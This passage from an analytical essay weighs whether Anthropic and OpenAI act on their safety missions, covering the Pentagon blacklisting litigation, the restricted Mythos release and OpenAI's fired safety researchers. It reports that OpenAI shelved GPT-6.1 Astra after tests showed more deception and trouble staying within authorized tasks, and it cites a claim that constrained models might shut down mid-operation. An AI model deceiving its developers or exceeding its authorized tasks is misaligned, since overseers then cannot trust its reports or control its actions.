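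Anthropic's challenge persuaded one court but not another. Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, so two courts heard the case. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, quotes her observation that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which she thought was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

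In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

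If Anthropic eventually wins, it may recover some of the business. That wouldn't make the refusal less sincere, since nobody could have known in February how the courts would rule. The refusal may not have made the public any safer, because the Pentagon could buy AI from other companies.

### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic limited access to Mythos to selected organizations, through a program called Glasswing, because it feared what people might do with the model's cyber abilities. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post, reports that the company extended the program in June to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and health care.

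Anthropic knew it was giving up sales, and those sales may have been valuable. It expected that many other companies might have similar models within six to 12 months, and might release them without similar safeguards. A company can charge the most while it has a lead, and Anthropic limited its customers for part of that time.

Anthropic limited access to Mythos, but it could widen access whenever it liked, as it did in June. Withholding a model for being too powerful is also good publicity because it advertises the model's power, and critics have compared warnings about AI to a pitch deck for the same reason. A company that cared only about profit might have done the same, because a major cyberattack using Mythos could have brought lawsuits and strict regulation. Sales figures, or a record of customers Anthropic turned away, would help show how much it gave up.

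### OpenAI's shelved model

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

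OpenAI gave up revenue and let its rivals get further ahead, at least for a while. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay to its next major release probably lasted only weeks. OpenAI has also said that stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases, and repeated delays would cost it much more than a single delay.

The decision was sensible, but an opportunist would probably have made it too. Few businesses want to pay for an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. Another incident after July's attack on Hugging Face could also have been disastrous for OpenAI. Mythos is a slightly better test case, because the people most at risk from a model that is good at hacking are outsiders rather than paying customers.

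### OpenAI's dismissed researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired dispute the company's account and accuse it of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak, one of the three, reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, was handled, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers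 in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

If OpenAI is right, its mission and its interests didn't conflict, because a company building dangerous technology has to keep some information secret for everyone's sake. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for work that its mission requires. The policies, the messages to METR and OpenAI's treatment of similar breaches by other staff could show which account is closer to the truth, but the companies' mission statements can't.

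The dismissals also matter for the hope that employees who believe in the mission will keep a company honest. OpenAI lost three people who were willing to argue with it about safety. Even if the three did break the rules, their colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders, and METR may learn less from them.
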